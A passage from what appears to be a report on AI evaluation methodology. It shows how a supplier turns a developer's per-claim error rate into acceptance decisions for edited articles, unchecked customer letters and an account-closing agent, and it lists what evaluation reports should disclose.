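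The best model failed one of its 75 attempts, five on each of 15 tasks, for a pass rate of 98.7% with an interval from 96% to 100%. But if the 15 tasks are a random sample of similar work, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks it would fail at least once in five attempts is 28%. A company with thousands of different tasks should find that bound much less reassuring than the 98.7% pass rate.

### One model in three uses

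Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Suppose an energy supplier is considering three uses for one model, and the developer reports only that 1% of the model's claims are wrong. The supplier chooses an error unit and a limit for each use.

| Use | Unit | Monthly exposure | Acceptance limit per month |
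|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles that an editor checks | Claim | 6,000 claims in 200 articles | 10 wrong claims published |
| Letters sent unchecked | Letter | 20,000 letters with ten claims each | 100 letters with a serious error (0.5%) |
| Agent that closes accounts in 40 steps | Task | 1,000 accounts | 20 accounts closed wrongly (2%) |

#### Articles checked by an editor

For the articles, the supplier counts errors by claim because the editor can correct one claim and keep the rest. At an error rate of 1%, the drafts contain 60 wrong claims a month. If the editor catches 90% of them, six reach the public, which is within the limit. The model would stay within the limit at any error rate up to about 1.7%. Clustering doesn't affect this calculation because the supplier cares about the expected number of errors.

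The supplier still has to check that the 1% applies to its own articles. Suppose it grades 100 drafts with 30 claims each, finds that 1% of the claims are wrong, and estimates a correlation of 0.05 between errors in the same draft. The 3,000 claims then provide about as much information as 1,200 independent ones, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1.5%, which is low enough.

The number of published errors depends on the editor as much as on the model. If the editor caught only 80% of the errors, 12 would be published each month and the supplier would exceed its limit. The supplier should measure the editor's catch rate too, preferably late in a working day, when attention may have faded.

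#### Letters sent unchecked

A customer who receives a letter with a wrong amount or deadline may lose money, and nobody will catch the mistake first. The supplier therefore counts letters with at least one serious error. If every wrong claim were serious, the developer's 1% error rate per claim would be enough to reject the model. Even if the errors were concentrated in as few letters as possible, at least 1% of the letters would contain one, which is twice the limit.

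If only one wrong claim in ten is serious, between 0.1% and 1% of letters contain a serious error. The 0.5% limit falls inside this range, so the supplier can't tell from the claim-level rate whether the letters meet it and has to grade whole letters.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 0.5%, the supplier would need about 600 letters without a single serious error. But if the true rate were 0.3%, which is acceptable, the model would have only a 16% chance of passing that test. If the test found serious errors in 0.3% of letters, it would take about 3,700 letters to bring the 95% upper bound below 0.5%. Grading that many letters is expensive, and the supplier may prefer to have a person check the letters that mention amounts or deadlines.

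#### An agent that closes accounts

The developer's 1% is a rate of wrong claims, so it doesn't measure how often the agent takes wrong actions, such as closing the wrong account. Even a step-level error rate wouldn't be enough to predict how often the agent fails whole tasks, because that also depends on how many mistakes it repairs. If errors occurred independently on 1% of steps, the agent would fail about 33% of its 40-step tasks if it repaired none of its mistakes, but only about 4% if it repaired nine in ten. The supplier should therefore test whole tasks and check the final state of each account.

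Suppose the agent completes 300 runs with no failures. If each run used a different account, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the agent passes. If the runs used 60 accounts five times each, the bound lies between 1% and 5%, depending on how strongly attempts at the same account are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives 2.2%, just over the limit, so the agent does not pass.

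Refunds to the wrong person need their own limit. The agent closes 12,000 accounts a year, so if the supplier could tolerate only one such refund a year, it would need about 36,000 test tasks without that error to show that the agent meets the limit. Requiring an employee to approve each refund would be far cheaper.

### What a report has to state

A developer can't anticipate every use, but it can publish enough for others to convert its error rate. Kaur and Zhao both propose detailed records for this purpose. A report needs at least:

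- the unit, where it begins and ends, and what counts as an error, including how the evaluator treats refusals and unfinished work;
- the exact number of errors and the exact number of units;
- how many small units each large one contains, such as claims per response or steps per task, and how much this number varies;
- how many of the large units contained no errors, one error, two errors and so on;
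- how many attempts the system made at each task, and whether it started afresh each time;
- who or what graded the results, with the grader's rates of missed errors and false alarms;
- where the test cases came from, and how closely they match actual use;
- the version of the model, its settings and the tools it could use.

Most of this takes little extra work because an evaluator already has the results of each trial. Measuring the grader's mistakes takes more work because people have to check a sample. Publishing every result would allow even more conversions, and Princeton University recommends releasing full transcripts of agents' work. When transcripts contain customers' conversations, publishing counts is a reasonable substitute.

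Suppose a developer reports that it graded 500 letters with ten claims each and found no wrong claims in 480 letters, one in each of 12, two in each of five, and six in each of three. A reader can work out that 40 of the 5,000 claims were wrong, or 0.8%, and that 20 of the 500 letters contained an error, or 4%. The independence formula, applied to the 0.8% alone, would have put the share of letters with an error at 7.7%. To find the share of customers who received at least one faulty letter, the reader would also need to know which letters went to the same customer.
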